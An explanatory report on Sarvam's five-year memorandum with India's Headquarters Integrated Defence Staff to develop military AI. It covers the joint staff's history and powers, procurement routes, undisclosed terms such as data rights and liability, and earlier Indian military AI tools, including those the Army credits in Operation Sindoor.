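# Sarvam's five-year agreement to build AI for India's armed forces

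## Who are Sarvam and Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff?

On 27 October 2026, Sarvam, an artificial intelligence (AI) company in Bengaluru, announced a memorandum of understanding (MoU) with Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff (HQ IDS). HQ IDS is the joint staff in India's Ministry of Defence that serves the Army, Navy and Air Force. An MoU is a signed document that sets out what two parties intend to do together, usually without binding them to buy or deliver anything. This one runs for five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026), and is a framework for AI projects across the three services.

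HQ IDS mainly plans and coordinates for the armed services and has little power to command them. Sarvam is three years old, and most of its known business is Indian-language voice and document software for companies and government agencies.

### Why India created a joint staff

India and Pakistan fought a short war in the mountains around Kargil, in Kashmir, in early summer 1999. Three days after it ended, the Indian government appointed a committee under K. Subrahmanyam, a strategic analyst, to find out what had gone wrong. The committee's report reached Parliament in February 2000. That April, the government formed a Group of Ministers to review the whole national security system, as the Ministry of Defence later told Parliament.

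One problem was that the three services planned and fought separately. Satish Dua, a lieutenant general who headed HQ IDS from 2016 to 2018, describes this habit in *HQ Integrated Defence Staff in the National Security Structure* (2019). He writes that the Air Force hardly took part in the 1962 war with China. When gunmen attacked the Pathankot airbase in January 2016, more than a division of Army units was just outside the base's wall, but troops flew in from Delhi to respond. The attack came more than fourteen years after HQ IDS opened, so a joint headquarters in the capital had not by itself changed which troops responded.

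The ministers' task force on defence management proposed a Chief of Defence Staff (CDS), a vice chief and a joint headquarters. With a CDS, the government would get military advice from one person instead of three service chiefs with different interests. The government agreed to create the headquarters but postponed appointing a CDS. The headquarters, HQ IDS, opened on 1 October 2001, the date commemorated in the Press Information Bureau's *Headquarters, Integrated Defence Staff celebrates its 23rd Raising Day* (2023). The officer who would have been vice chief ran it as Chief of Integrated Defence Staff to the Chairman, Chiefs of Staff Committee (CISC). The three service chiefs took turns as chairman while still running their own services.

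This arrangement lasted eighteen years. At one point the Ministry of Defence told Parliament that it had carried out 63 of the 75 recommendations on defence management, and that the eight about the CDS were waiting on talks with political parties. By Dua's account, the services also took 13 years to agree to ask for a full-time chairman, which they did in 2017.

### What HQ IDS does

Much of the staff's work is planning what the forces will need. Dua said the staff wrote a 15-year outlook, a five-year acquisition plan and an annual plan, and that only the annual plan had a firm budget. Its officers also check whether the equipment in each proposed purchase will work with that of the other services, and they can arrange for the services to buy together. They use software to track every large purchase through the procurement system.

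Other branches prepare joint operations and exercises, coordinate disaster relief, set joint training policy and compare India's military strength with that of other countries. The Defence Intelligence Agency, part of HQ IDS, combines military intelligence from the three services and manages the units that process imagery and intercepted signals. HQ IDS has also gained joint organisations for space, cyber operations and special forces. The MoU covers the joint organisations under HQ IDS as well as the three services, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026).

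Dua was proud of the staff, but in 2019 he wrote that the services had become "only marginally" more integrated. He said the operations branch would stay in "coordination mode" until the fighting commands were joint.

### What it can order and buy

According to the Ministry of Defence, the Cabinet Committee on Security approved the post of CDS on 24 December 2019, and General Bipin Rawat, a former Army chief, became the first CDS a week later. The CDS is permanent chairman of the Chiefs of Staff Committee, with HQ IDS as the supporting staff and the CISC as deputy. The CDS is also secretary, or top official, of the Department of Military Affairs, which the government created within the Ministry of Defence at the same time as the post. The department's remit includes the three service headquarters and HQ IDS.

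According to *Cabinet approves creation of the post of Chief of Defence Staff*, published on the prime minister's website, PMINDIA, the CDS has no military command over the three service chiefs, so that the advice the government receives stays impartial. Each chief continues to advise the defence minister on his own service. The CDS does, however, command the joint cyber and space organisations.

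The post has gained some authority since. In June 2025 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, allowed the CDS to issue joint instructions and joint orders to all three services, according to *Raksha Mantri authorises CDS & Secretary, DMA to issue Joint Instructions* on his website. ("Raksha Mantri" is Hindi for defence minister.) Previously, each service issued its own version. The first of these joint orders set out how to approve, publish and number later ones. This power is useful for setting common rules, such as a shared data standard, but is much more limited than the power to direct operations.

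To direct operations jointly, India would need theatre commands, in which one officer controls units of all three services in a region. It has planned them for years. Anit Mukherjee, director of the think tank Carnegie India, wrote in *A Halting Turn* (2026) that the military still had single-service commands in August 2026 despite a mandate with a deadline. He blamed institutional infighting, which he said only political intent could end. The Air Force has been the most openly doubtful. Its chief asked in August 2025, "Why do we need a joint structure?", according to a Hindustan Times article in DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2025), a digest from the government's defence research organisation. HQ IDS can therefore recommend software to an Army corps or a naval fleet, and perhaps standardise it, but each service decides whether its commanders use it in operations.

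Responsibility for buying is also shared. Indian budgets separate day-to-day spending from capital acquisitions, which are purchases of lasting assets such as ships, aircraft or large computer systems. The Cabinet made the Department of Military Affairs responsible for the services' procurement, except for capital acquisitions. Major capital proposals go to the Defence Acquisition Council under the defence minister. The CDS sits on the council and ranks the services' competing proposals against the money likely to be available. HQ IDS can therefore shape a requirement, argue that three services should share one system and help advance the proposal, while the ministry concludes the contract. Neither the Cabinet decision nor Dua's account gives a sum that HQ IDS may spend on its own authority.

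A young company can wait a long time for an agreement to lead to a purchase. Mukherjee, who is mostly positive about the reforms, writes that start-ups with deployable products sometimes run into "an archaic, slow and process driven procurement system".

HQ IDS signs agreements on the forces' behalf. In March 2026 it signed one with the Space Applications Centre of ISRO, India's space agency, to maintain existing satellite communication nodes and provide more of them, as reported in News On AIR's *Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff signs MoU with Space Applications Centre, ISRO* (2026). The Sarvam agreement is far broader than that narrow job on equipment already in use, and Business Standard describes HQ IDS's role in it as "facilitating the engagement".

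An AI supplier still has a good reason to start with the joint staff. Rajnath Singh complained in September 2025 that "If the Army developed something, it remained with the Army", and that the other two services were no better, according to an Indian Express report in the same DRDO digest. In its announcement, which the news agency IANS carried in Prokerala's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026), Sarvam promises all three services the same models, with lessons from one service's projects feeding into the next. HQ IDS can offer this on behalf of all three, which no single service could do, but it needs their cooperation to deliver it, and the theatre commands are a discouraging precedent.

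### Who was in charge in October 2026

The senior officers were new to their posts. General N.S. Raja Subramani was CDS and secretary of the Department of Military Affairs. He was military adviser at the National Security Council Secretariat when the government named him CDS in May, according to News On AIR's *Lieutenant General N S Raja Subramani appointed new Chief of Defence Staff* (2026). The Pioneer's *General NS Raja Subramani takes charge* reports that he succeeded General Anil Chauhan at the end of that month as India's third CDS.

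Air Marshal Tejinder Singh, who began his career as a fighter pilot, became CISC, the day-to-day head of HQ IDS, on 1 July, according to Odisha Diary's *Air Marshal Tejinder Singh takes over as CISC* (2026). His predecessor, Air Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, became Vice Chief of the Air Staff the same day, according to DT Next's *Air Marshal Dixit takes charge as VCAS* (2026). Rajnath Singh remained defence minister. Both officers had been in post for less than five months when Sarvam made its announcement. Chauhan served as CDS for less than the agreement's five years, so other people may well be in charge when it ends.

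### Sarvam

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam in 2023. Both had worked with AI4Bharat, a group at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, according to the investor site NiftyTrader. Kumar, Sarvam's chief executive, co-founded the group, which builds open-source AI for Indian languages, and teaches at the institute as an adjunct. Raghavan had been chief product manager and biometric architect of Aadhaar, the government's biometric identity system, according to a Business Today profile from early 2026.

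The company's standing with the government comes largely from the IndiaAI Mission, a public programme to build AI in India. Sarvam was the first start-up the mission supported. By February 2026 it was one of 12 organisations the mission had selected to build Indian foundation models, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a government backgrounder with a promotional tone.

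A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data, such as text from millions of documents, and then adapt to many tasks. Older AI systems usually did one task, so a program that recognised number plates could not translate a letter. A single foundation model can translate the letter, summarise it and answer questions about it, and with some further training it can do the same for maintenance manuals or intelligence reports. This makes one model appealing for three services, but a fault in it can affect every application that depends on it. Sarvam unveiled two foundation models at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The company names the larger one, Sarvam 105B, as the model for its defence work.

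Sarvam's ordinary business is civilian. Raghavan told Business Today that the most immediate revenue would come from helping companies and public bodies deal with large numbers of people, because the last step of a sale or service in India almost always happens by voice and in a local language. Sarvam's customers include SBI Life, an insurer, and Tata Capital, a lender. It also works on voice services and fraud alerts with the Unique Identification Authority of India, the agency behind Aadhaar. The states of Odisha and Tamil Nadu are its partners in computing centres that were still planned when the Press Information Bureau described them.

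Sarvam is small for what it has taken on. Kumar said in early 2026 that 30 to 40 people were working on its models, about 15 of them in the core group that built the language models. That count excludes sales staff and the engineers who install systems for customers. Later in the year, when it announced Sarvam Circle, a programme for partner firms, Sarvam said it handled more than 2 million voice conversations and roughly 10 million requests from other software to its models each day. The partners include HCLTech and IBM, which suggests that Sarvam plans to rely on bigger firms for some of the installation work. In November 2026, two weeks after the defence announcement, Business Today's *Sarvam's next big bet* (2026) reported that Sashikumar Sreedharan, a former managing director of Google Cloud India, was joining as president and chief business officer.

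Chanakya, a division that Sarvam describes as firewalled from the rest of the company, handles the military work. According to the announcement, the armed forces will get foundation models and "agentic infrastructure", the software needed to run AI agents. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by using software tools. For example, an agent asked which vehicles in a depot need new parts could search the maintenance records, compare them with the stock list and draft an order for the missing parts. A plain chatbot could answer only from its training or from text the user pastes in. Agents save the user work, but they add the risk that a mistake leads to a wrong action, such as sending an incorrect order.

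Much military software also has to be air-gapped, meaning it runs on computers with no connection to the internet or other outside networks. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at Sarvam investor Lightspeed, cited defence to Business Today as the example of a customer that may need this. An AI service available only through the supplier's cloud won't work, so the model has to run on the military's own machines, and someone has to carry in each update by hand. Sarvam's system for the identification authority was also meant to run on the customer's own secure premises, but on-premises machines can still be connected to outside networks.

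## What did they agree, and what remains undisclosed?

Sarvam and HQ IDS have each publicly described the agreement, but neither has published the document they signed. Most news reports repeat Sarvam's press release with small changes. The release describes the kinds of work Sarvam will do and the parts of the forces it will work for, but gives no price, delivery date or first project. Before any unit can pay Sarvam for software, someone in the services or the ministry will have to approve a separate purchase.

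### The announcement

HQ IDS seems to have announced the agreement on 26 October, a day before Sarvam did, according to a Zee Business story that appears in Simplify's *Sarvam*, a company profile on a jobs website. Zee Business added that Sarvam was careful to say it had signed with HQ IDS and not directly with the Ministry of Defence. Some coverage blurred this distinction. The news agency PTI's report, in Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026), opens with a five-year agreement "with the Ministry of Defence" and only then names HQ IDS. That isn't wrong, since HQ IDS is part of the ministry, but a reader could easily conclude that the ministry had decided to buy something.

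PTI and Zee Business reported a five-year term, but Business Standard and the news agency IANS did not mention it. If the term began in October 2026, it would end in October 2031. Neither side has said when it began or whether it can be renewed.

### What Sarvam would provide

Sarvam's main task is to "design, develop and deploy" AI applications for the operational, training and decision-support needs of the three services, and then to provide technical support. Designing means working out with a unit what the software should do. Developing means adapting a model and building a usable program around it, and deploying means getting that program to run on military computers. Support will probably take the longest, because documents, equipment and models change after the first installation.

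Decision-support software gathers, ranks or recommends information for a person who makes the decision. "Operational" is the vaguest of the three needs. It could cover software that translates intercepted radio messages, plans supply convoys or helps choose targets, and the release gives no further detail.

The possible users range from a naval dockyard to a team of imagery analysts under HQ IDS. Nothing published requires any of them to take part. HQ IDS's job is to facilitate the work, which could mean introducing Sarvam to units, comparing the units' requests and spotting when two services want the same thing. Neither side has said that HQ IDS must supply data or computers, or guarantee a minimum number of orders.

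Besides the foundation models and agent software, the participants would share what Sarvam calls "geospatial and perception systems". Geospatial software works with maps, satellite images and locations, while perception software interprets the output of cameras, radars and other sensors. Both differ from the company's usual work in speech and documents. In September 2026, its vision model became able to read handwriting in Indian languages, according to Simplify. That is useful for old paper records but isn't evidence that the model can find a vehicle in a satellite image.

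Sharing one set of tools should save work. The forces could check a model's security once instead of three times, and a glossary of military abbreviations made for the Army could help the Air Force. In the version of its release carried by IANS, Sarvam doesn't explain how doctrine and lessons from one service's projects would be passed on to the next. The services could exchange written reports, or Sarvam could retrain a shared model on data from all three. Retraining would raise harder questions about secrecy, because a model can sometimes reproduce training data for users not cleared to see it.

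The most ambitious item is an "AI fabric" that, according to Business Standard, connects elements of India's defence capabilities. The term has no standard technical meaning, but it most likely refers to a layer of software through which existing military systems could exchange data and use the same models. Unlike a translation program, which a unit can use without changing its other systems, a fabric would need access to databases, radios and sensors that other companies built and that different services control. HQ IDS could help by setting common data standards, but Sarvam would still need every system's owner to cooperate. Business Standard lists the fabric among projects "of critical importance" that the two sides will take up, but gives no design, budget or date.

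Sarvam also said the AI layer should be built in India and run on sovereign infrastructure, meaning computing that the Indian state or Indian firms control. Business Standard describes this as the company's objective. Neither side has said whose computers the forces will use or how much foreign technology they may contain.

### How the accounts differ

Sarvam's release gives more detail about combat than HQ IDS's statement, at least as newspapers reported it. Sarvam lists decision support, target acquisition and data fusion "across the sensor-to-shooter loop". Target acquisition means detecting, identifying and locating something precisely enough to use a weapon against it. Data fusion combines reports from several sensors into one picture. The sensor-to-shooter loop is the sequence of detecting an object, deciding on an attack, carrying it out and assessing the result.

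HQ IDS and Sarvam agreed to collaborate on AI applications, research, knowledge management, training and decision support, according to Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026). HQ IDS spoke of "secure, sovereign and scalable" AI. The news site Beats in Brief, whose report also appears on Simplify, reported that HQ IDS also stressed data sovereignty and responsible AI.

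This is too little evidence to conclude that HQ IDS wanted to keep targeting quiet or hadn't agreed to it. The Hindustan Times list is a newspaper's summary of an official statement, and headings as broad as "AI applications" and "decision support" could easily include targeting software. The armed forces have also used AI for targeting before. Business Today (2026) reported that officials had confirmed the military used AI to help identify enemy positions in Pakistan during Operation Sindoor in 2025.

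HQ IDS's list also includes research and knowledge management, which are missing from the press versions of Sarvam's release. Knowledge management means storing an organisation's documents and experience so that people can find them later. It is the part of the agreement closest to what Sarvam already sells, so it is a plausible place to start.

The news reports also differ on whether the focus areas are the Ministry of Defence's or Sarvam's. In the text that IANS carried, the MoU advances the ministry's "direction on military AI", and target acquisition is one of the focus areas of that direction. Business Standard shortened this to "The focus areas include", which makes targeting sound like a specific part of Sarvam's job. The IANS wording may mean only that Sarvam is placing its agreement within a wider government policy. Until someone publishes the signed text, which would settle the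 question, the safest reading is that Sarvam expects targeting work to be possible under the MoU, but there is no public evidence that anyone has ordered it.

Some later articles made claims that the release doesn't support. Sarvam promised that human oversight would remain over operational decisions. An article in the business magazine TradeFlock, also published on Simplify, presented this as a government assurance that humans "will always keep total, final control over all battlefield actions". It also described a single "AI Brain" through which an Army tank's software could instantly pass its lessons to a Navy ship.

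### What neither side has published

The two sides have not disclosed the agreement's text, its value, the first projects, or whether Sarvam has exclusive rights. They have also published nothing about data rights, liability, acceptance tests, limits on use, or what happens when the agreement ends. Some secrecy is normal in defence, and a framework like this may not contain all these terms. If it doesn't, each later contract will have to settle the missing ones.

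The MoU's value is easily confused with the budget of a separate proposal. *India Eyes ₹300 Crore Defence AI Hub* (Kaur, 2026) reported in April that Sarvam and other start-ups were discussing a defence AI centre with the ministry that would cost ₹300 crore (3 billion rupees). Nothing public connects that budget to the MoU, which may well have no value of its own, since frameworks often leave prices to later orders.

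Sarvam probably isn't the forces' only AI supplier. *India Eyes Homegrown AI for Defence* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported in May that the ministry was also talking to BharatGen, a government-backed project building Indian AI models. In January, the Army had signed its own MoU with the Indian Institute of Science, a research university in Bengaluru, to develop an AI system (News On AIR, *Indian Army signs MoU with IISc Bengaluru to develop indigenous AI system*, 2026). Aviation & Defence Universe reported that the Army also chose CoRover, an Indian company with its own language model, for a laboratory where soldiers learn to build AI agents. The laboratory's work overlaps directly with the agent software Sarvam is offering. A secret exclusivity clause is possible, but it would fit badly with these arrangements.

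Data rights may turn out to be the most important gap. The Indian Navy has set strict terms for them in a competition for naval AI models, run through iDEX, the defence ministry's programme for start-ups and other small innovators. The source code, training data, training software and model weights must remain the "exclusive intellectual property of the Indian Navy". (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model.) The winner must also train naval personnel to update and redeploy the models "without ongoing vendor dependency".

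Sarvam's agreement may or may not contain anything similar. If the company adapts its 105B model using thousands of Army maintenance reports, the Army would presumably keep the reports, but the adapted weights could belong to either side. Sarvam would want to reuse what it had learned, and its plan to share lessons between services depends on some reuse. The Army would want to keep its information out of the company's civilian products. Chanakya's separation from the rest of Sarvam is meant to help with this, but the company hasn't explained how the firewall works or who checks it.

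Software must pass an acceptance test before the customer takes delivery and pays in full. For a language model, the test could be several hundred questions from real users, with a maximum number of wrong answers. The forces would need to repeat it after every update, because a new version can fail on questions that the old one answered correctly. Liability terms would determine who pays if the software passes but still causes damage, for example by giving the wrong instructions for repairing an engine. The only limit on use that either side has announced is human oversight of operational decisions, which doesn't specify which uses are forbidden.

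The terms for ending the agreement matter more because Sarvam is a young company whose ownership is changing. HCLTech, an Indian IT services company, owned 10.5% of Sarvam after investing $150 million in June 2026, in a round that valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion. On 28 October, according to news stories on Simplify, the news site Inc42 reported that Cognizant, a US-listed IT services company, was in talks to invest at a valuation of $3.5 billion to $4 billion. The forces would want to know whether they keep usable copies of the software if Sarvam is sold, fails or stops supporting an old version. They would also want a say if a new investor gained influence over the company.

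### What the MoU binds them to do

Indian courts decide whether an MoU is a contract by looking at its terms and what the parties intended, not at its title. The Indian Contract Act of 1872 requires, among other things, free consent and lawful consideration, which is what each side gives or promises in return. The Act also makes an agreement void if its meaning can't be established. A general promise to develop AI for the forces, with no named product, price or date, would be hard to enforce.

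Parts of an MoU can still be binding. The parties often intend a confidentiality clause to bind them even when the rest is only a statement of plans. A clause that gives the forces ownership of their data could be binding too. Without the text, outsiders can't tell which clauses, if any, Sarvam and HQ IDS meant to be binding.

Article 299 of India's Constitution also requires the government to make contracts in the President's name and have an authorised person sign them on the President's behalf. The rule protects public money from informal promises by officials, so an encouraging letter from a general doesn't commit the government to buying software.

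A supplier without a valid contract may still be compensated for work it has already done. In *State of West Bengal v. B.K. Mondal and Sons* (1962), a builder had put up storage sheds and other structures at the request of state officials, without a contract in the required form. India's Supreme Court held that the contract was invalid, but that the state had to compensate the builder because the state had accepted the work and benefited from it. The case was about an earlier version of the same rule. Sarvam might make a similar argument if a unit asked for a program and went on using it without paying. Compensation would be a poor substitute for a contract, because it covers only past work and a company hiring engineers needs to know about future income.

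The MoU is still useful to Sarvam because it gives the company a reason to meet units and learn about their problems before they write formal requirements. It may also help Sarvam recruit staff and attract investors. HQ IDS has committed to little, as long as it hasn't promised any orders.

### From a request to a contract

Suppose the Navy wants an assistant for engineers on its frigates. An engineer would describe a fault, and the software would find the relevant manual pages and any earlier reports of the same problem. It would run on an onboard computer because the ship can't count on an outside connection at sea.

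The Navy's maintenance staff would first describe what they need. HQ IDS could ask whether Army workshops or Air Force bases want something similar, and Sarvam could show an early version using unclassified manuals. The MoU would be most helpful at this stage. Neither side has said who would pay for such trials.

The next step depends on which budget the money comes from. If the Navy already has suitable computers and only wants to pay a yearly fee for software and support, it may be able to use its revenue budget, which covers day-to-day spending. Officers can approve revenue purchases up to limits set by their post. Rajnath Singh released new limits in June 2026, the first revision since 2021, as reported in ANI's *Rajnath Singh Releases DFPDS-2026 for Rs 1.25 Lakh Crore Defence Boost* (2026). They cover purchases worth more than 1.25 trillion rupees a year, and the limits for research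 and for replacing foreign products with Indian ones have doubled. The changes are meant to move decisions closer to officers in the field, according to Business Standard's *Beyond financial powers* (2026).

This may be the fastest way to buy a small project. The officer would normally still have to invite competing bids or justify using a single supplier. Nothing published about the MoU exempts Sarvam from this requirement.

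A system for the whole fleet, with new computers on every ship, would probably count as a capital purchase. The Defence Acquisition Procedure of 2020 still governed those in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *Buying arms faster* (2026), although the ministry had begun work on reforming it in 2025. The main steps are as follows:

1. The Navy asks companies what they could supply, then writes its requirements. It might ask that the assistant work without a connection and show the manual page behind every answer.
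2. The ministry grants an "acceptance of necessity", a formal decision that the Navy needs the system. This also sets the quantity, the estimated cost and the type of purchase, with preference for products designed in India.
3. The ministry or the Navy sends a request for proposals to suitable companies, which could include Sarvam's rivals.
4. A committee checks the written offers, and the Navy tests the products that pass. For this system the tests could take place on a frigate with its usual crew.
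5. Another committee compares the prices of the products that passed and negotiates, normally with the lowest bidder.
6. An authority with sufficient financial powers approves the spending, and the government signs the contract.

Sarvam could therefore help the Navy work out what it needs in the first step and lose to a cheaper competitor in the fifth. Rivals could also complain that Sarvam's early access let it shape the requirements around its own product. The Navy could reduce that risk by specifying the results it wants, such as how often the assistant finds the right page, without naming a model.

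Even official approval can come well before any sale. Business Standard reported that in late October 2026 the Defence Acquisition Council approved proposals worth 2.12 trillion rupees for helicopters, drones, artillery, air defence and other equipment. Such approvals normally belong to the second step, with bids, tests and negotiations still to come, and the Sarvam MoU comes before the first step.

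India has money for such purchases. In October 2026 the defence secretary, Rajesh Kumar Singh, told industry to expect a modernisation budget of $20 billion to $25 billion a year for about a decade, with three-quarters of it for Indian suppliers. Business Standard argues that India is short of time. It cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which says Ukraine took about 11 years on average to acquire a new capability before Russia's invasion in 2022, and now takes 18 months. Ukraine also created a separate market with simpler rules and its own budget, mainly for unmanned and software-intensive systems. At Ukraine's old pace, Sarvam's five-year agreement would expire before the Navy received anything.

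Start-ups can also sell to the armed forces through iDEX, which the government started in 2018. A service publishes a problem, and eligible companies propose solutions. The winners receive grants in stages to build a prototype, usually adding money of their own. By 2024 an ordinary grant could reach ₹1.5 crore (15 million rupees), and the largest, for critical technologies, could reach ₹25 crore. If the prototype passes its trials, the service can buy it from the winner without a new competition. The programme is well established, and a June 2026 government document published by PIB lists it with the 2020 procedure among the reforms that strengthened Indian defence manufacturing.

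The Navy's competition for AI models shows that this route is open for work very similar to Sarvam's. Sarvam would have to meet the eligibility rules, and under that competition's terms it would give up ownership of everything it built. A small firm might accept those terms to win its first customer, but they would suit Sarvam less because it wants to sell the same technology to all three services.

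The chief of defence staff, General Raja Subramani, has suggested that companies take more of the risk. At an industry event in October he told manufacturers to "come up with an innovative product that we are compelled to buy", according to Business Standard's *Build first, sell later* (2026). His example was Anduril, an American company that develops military products with investors' money and then offers them to the armed forces. In India, the forces usually set detailed requirements and industry builds to them. Subramani also promised industry clearer information about what the forces will want over the next five to seven years.

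Sarvam falls between these approaches. It built its foundation models before this agreement, but a maintenance assistant or a targeting system would need the forces' data and advice from the start. If Subramani's remarks are a guide, the company may have to pay for some early versions itself.

### Reactions and follow-up

The agreement has received little independent analysis. Much of the coverage is favourable and adds few facts to the release. Business Standard called the MoU a step in the government's push for self-reliance in defence, and Beats in Brief called it significant for bringing Indian AI expertise into the forces. Both judgments are about the direction of policy, and neither outlet had a working product to assess.

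Hindustan Times' *Enabling AI to win India's wars* (2026), published on 12 November, is more questioning, with the introductory line "Some questions arise, some tactical, some strategic and some technical". The unpublished terms alone raise a tactical question (what a unit may use the software for), a strategic one (how far the forces would come to depend on one company) and a technical one (what tests a model has to pass).

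By early December 2026 neither side appeared to have announced an order or named a first project. Five or six weeks is a short time in defence procurement, so the lack of an announcement is a poor guide to whether the agreement will succeed. A published requirement, a funded trial or a signed contract would be evidence that the forces had begun to act on it.

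## What AI did India's armed forces already have, and why add a domestic model company?

India's armed forces had been building and buying AI for more than seven years when Sarvam signed its agreement, and by one count they had over 75 projects under way. The best known are specialised tools for jobs such as tracking enemy radars or watching shipping. Officers say some of them played an important part in the fighting against Pakistan in May 2025, before Sarvam had announced a defence division. The forces seem to have lacked a general model of their own and a common base that all three services could build on.

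### The 2018 task force and what followed

The Ministry of Defence set up a task force on military AI in February 2018. Its head was N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of Tata Sons, the Tata group's holding company, according to Daily Excelsior's *Artificial Intelligence roadmap for all defence PSUs put in place*. The task force wanted the ministry to appoint a data management officer, expand its data centres, build a network of test sites and teach AI in every defence training institute. It also asked for ₹1,000 crore (10 billion rupees) a year for five years, according to Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*.

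A year later the Ministry of Defence issued a four-page order, *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019), which created two bodies. The defence minister chairs one of them, the Defence AI Council, whose members include the three service chiefs, the head of HQ IDS and the national cyber security coordinator. The council is supposed to meet twice a year to set strategy, sort out problems with data sharing and review whether the forces use AI ethically and safely.

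The Defence AI Project Agency does the detailed work under the ministry's top official for defence production, and HQ IDS has representatives on it. The ministry asked the agency to adopt a "preferred technology stack", a standard set of software and hardware for everyone to build on. The agency was also to set technical standards, rank projects, release money as projects reached milestones, and write policies on intellectual property and choosing industry partners.

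Much of what Sarvam now offers the three services was therefore already a government task in 2019. It is not publicly known whether the agency ever settled on a stack, or whether its policy on industry partners influenced the choice of Sarvam.

The planned funding was 40% of what the task force had recommended. The agency was to get ₹100 crore a year for five years, and each of the three services was to set aside another ₹100 crore a year from its own budget, for a total of ₹400 crore a year. The law firm ELP, in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Indian Defence Services* (2023), considered ₹100 crore a year too little for one of the world's largest forces. In August 2022 a junior defence minister, Ajay Bhatt, told Parliament that the defence production department had earmarked ₹100 crore a year for the forces' AI projects, according to the Press Information Bureau (2022). His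 reply doesn't show how much the services used.

Progress is hard to judge from the official counts. State-owned defence companies had at one point completed 26 of 61 planned AI projects, and Bhatt elsewhere put the figures at 40 of 70. A completed project could be a prototype that no unit ever used.

The Air Force set up a unit called UDAAN for digitisation, automation and AI, which has been writing software for planning and analysing air campaigns. The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, a government defence laboratory, received ₹73.9 crore for a project to analyse intercepted signals, according to Indian Defence Industries' *Defence in Parliament* (2019). That approval came before the ministry created the council or the agency. The War Game Development Centre uses AI to write training scenarios so that commanders can practise against cyberattacks nobody has seen before, according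 to GovInsider's *To beat AI-powered attacks, India's Ministry of Defence is fighting fire*.

### Vision 2047 and the "direction on military AI"

HQ IDS produced its own longer-range plan, which Rajnath Singh released on 10 March 2026, according to News On AIR's *Defence Minister Rajnath Singh Releases Defence Forces Vision 2047 in New Delhi* (2026). The plan's main theme is closer coordination between the services in planning, operations and developing new capabilities.

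The plan lists AI and edge computing among the capabilities the forces must have by 2047, according to NiftyTrader (2026). Edge computing means processing data close to the sensor that collects it, for example on a vehicle or a ship, without first sending it to a distant data centre. Sarvam launched its Chanakya division on 29 March, less than three weeks after the plan came out. The company had been preparing the division for over a year, so the plan can't have prompted it, but it gave Sarvam very convenient evidence of demand.

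Vision 2047 may also be what Sarvam meant when it wrote that the MoU advances the ministry's "direction on military AI", though Sarvam named no document in the text that Prokerala carried. The 2019 order is an unlikely source for the focus areas in that passage, such as target acquisition and data fusion, because in it the ministry told its organisations to build AI into their strategies without naming any battlefield use. Vision 2047 fits better, since HQ IDS wrote it and released it seven months before the MoU. Sarvam could also have meant an unpublished instruction or the general trend of policy.

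The answer affects how much official backing the MoU has, because orders for targeting software would be more likely if a ministry document listed targeting as a priority.

### What the Army says AI did in Operation Sindoor

Operation Sindoor is India's name for its strikes on Pakistan in May 2025, which began a conflict that lasted from 7 to 10 May. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni gave the most detailed public account of AI in the operation at a press briefing in New Delhi on 6 October 2025. During the fighting, he headed the Army's Directorate General of Information Systems, which developed several of the tools he described. He was well informed, but he was also assessing his own directorate's work.

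Sahni said the Army had combined about 23 applications into one picture of operations, intelligence and supplies, according to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025). AI merged reports from many sensors and sources. Indian-made tools, including small language models, helped sort the information, assess threats and review the previous three hours. The joint control centre received heat maps, which helped commanders decide where to send resources first.

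He named two of the main systems, TRINETRA and the Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System (ECAS), according to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*. The Army has linked TRINETRA to SANJAY, its battlefield surveillance system. Radars and radios can be detected when they transmit, and different types have different frequencies and signal patterns. Software can compare a new signal with a library of old ones, suggest what kind of equipment sent it and track that equipment as it moves. Sahni said the Army had trained its model on about 26 years of data from Indian agencies and the armed services, and could tell which units the Pakistani equipment belonged to.

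A third tool, which the directorate had developed with the India Meteorological Department, forecast the weather deep inside Pakistan. A shell fired at long range can spend more than a minute in the air, so gunners have to allow for the wind along its path. The forecasts reached 72 hours ahead according to Rediff, or 48 according to ThePrint.

The reports also differ on accuracy. ThePrint quoted Sahni as saying that the model, combined with live data, achieved "94 percent accuracy" in locating equipment such as a gun or a missile unit. Rediff quoted him as claiming "over 90 per cent accuracy" for the electronic intelligence tool. The two figures are compatible, but neither report explains how the Army measured accuracy. In these quotations Sahni was talking about finding equipment, though The Tribune's headline, *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*, could give the impression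 that 94% of strikes hit their targets.

The 94% figure needs more explanation even as a measure of how well the software finds things. Suppose Pakistan had 200 radars near the border, and the software reported positions for 100 of them and got 94 right. The Army could truthfully claim 94% accuracy, although the software had missed 106 radars. The figure also depends on how close a reported position had to be to count as right. An error of a kilometre might be fine for deciding where to send a drone but far too large for aiming a gun.

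Sahni didn't disclose enough for outsiders to check the figure, and neither ThePrint nor Rediff mentions an independent review. Commercial satellite images might show a destroyed launcher, but they couldn't show whether the software, a drone pilot or an informant had found it first. Checking the figure properly would require the Army's list of predicted positions and a reliable record of where the equipment was. The Army has obvious reasons to keep both secret, though it could let another part of government see them.

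Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026) attributes the 26 years of data to the weather system, but both reports of the briefing connect the data with intelligence on Pakistani forces. The briefing reports are more likely to be right because they were closer to the event.

Sahni said that AI had shortened the "kill chain", another name for the sensor-to-shooter loop, and that people had stayed involved in decisions throughout. Neither report gives the time from detection to attack before and after the Army introduced the software. AI probably helped the Army's staff gather and sort information, since software does this well and the officer in charge described it in some detail. The evidence for the claims about speed and accuracy is much weaker.

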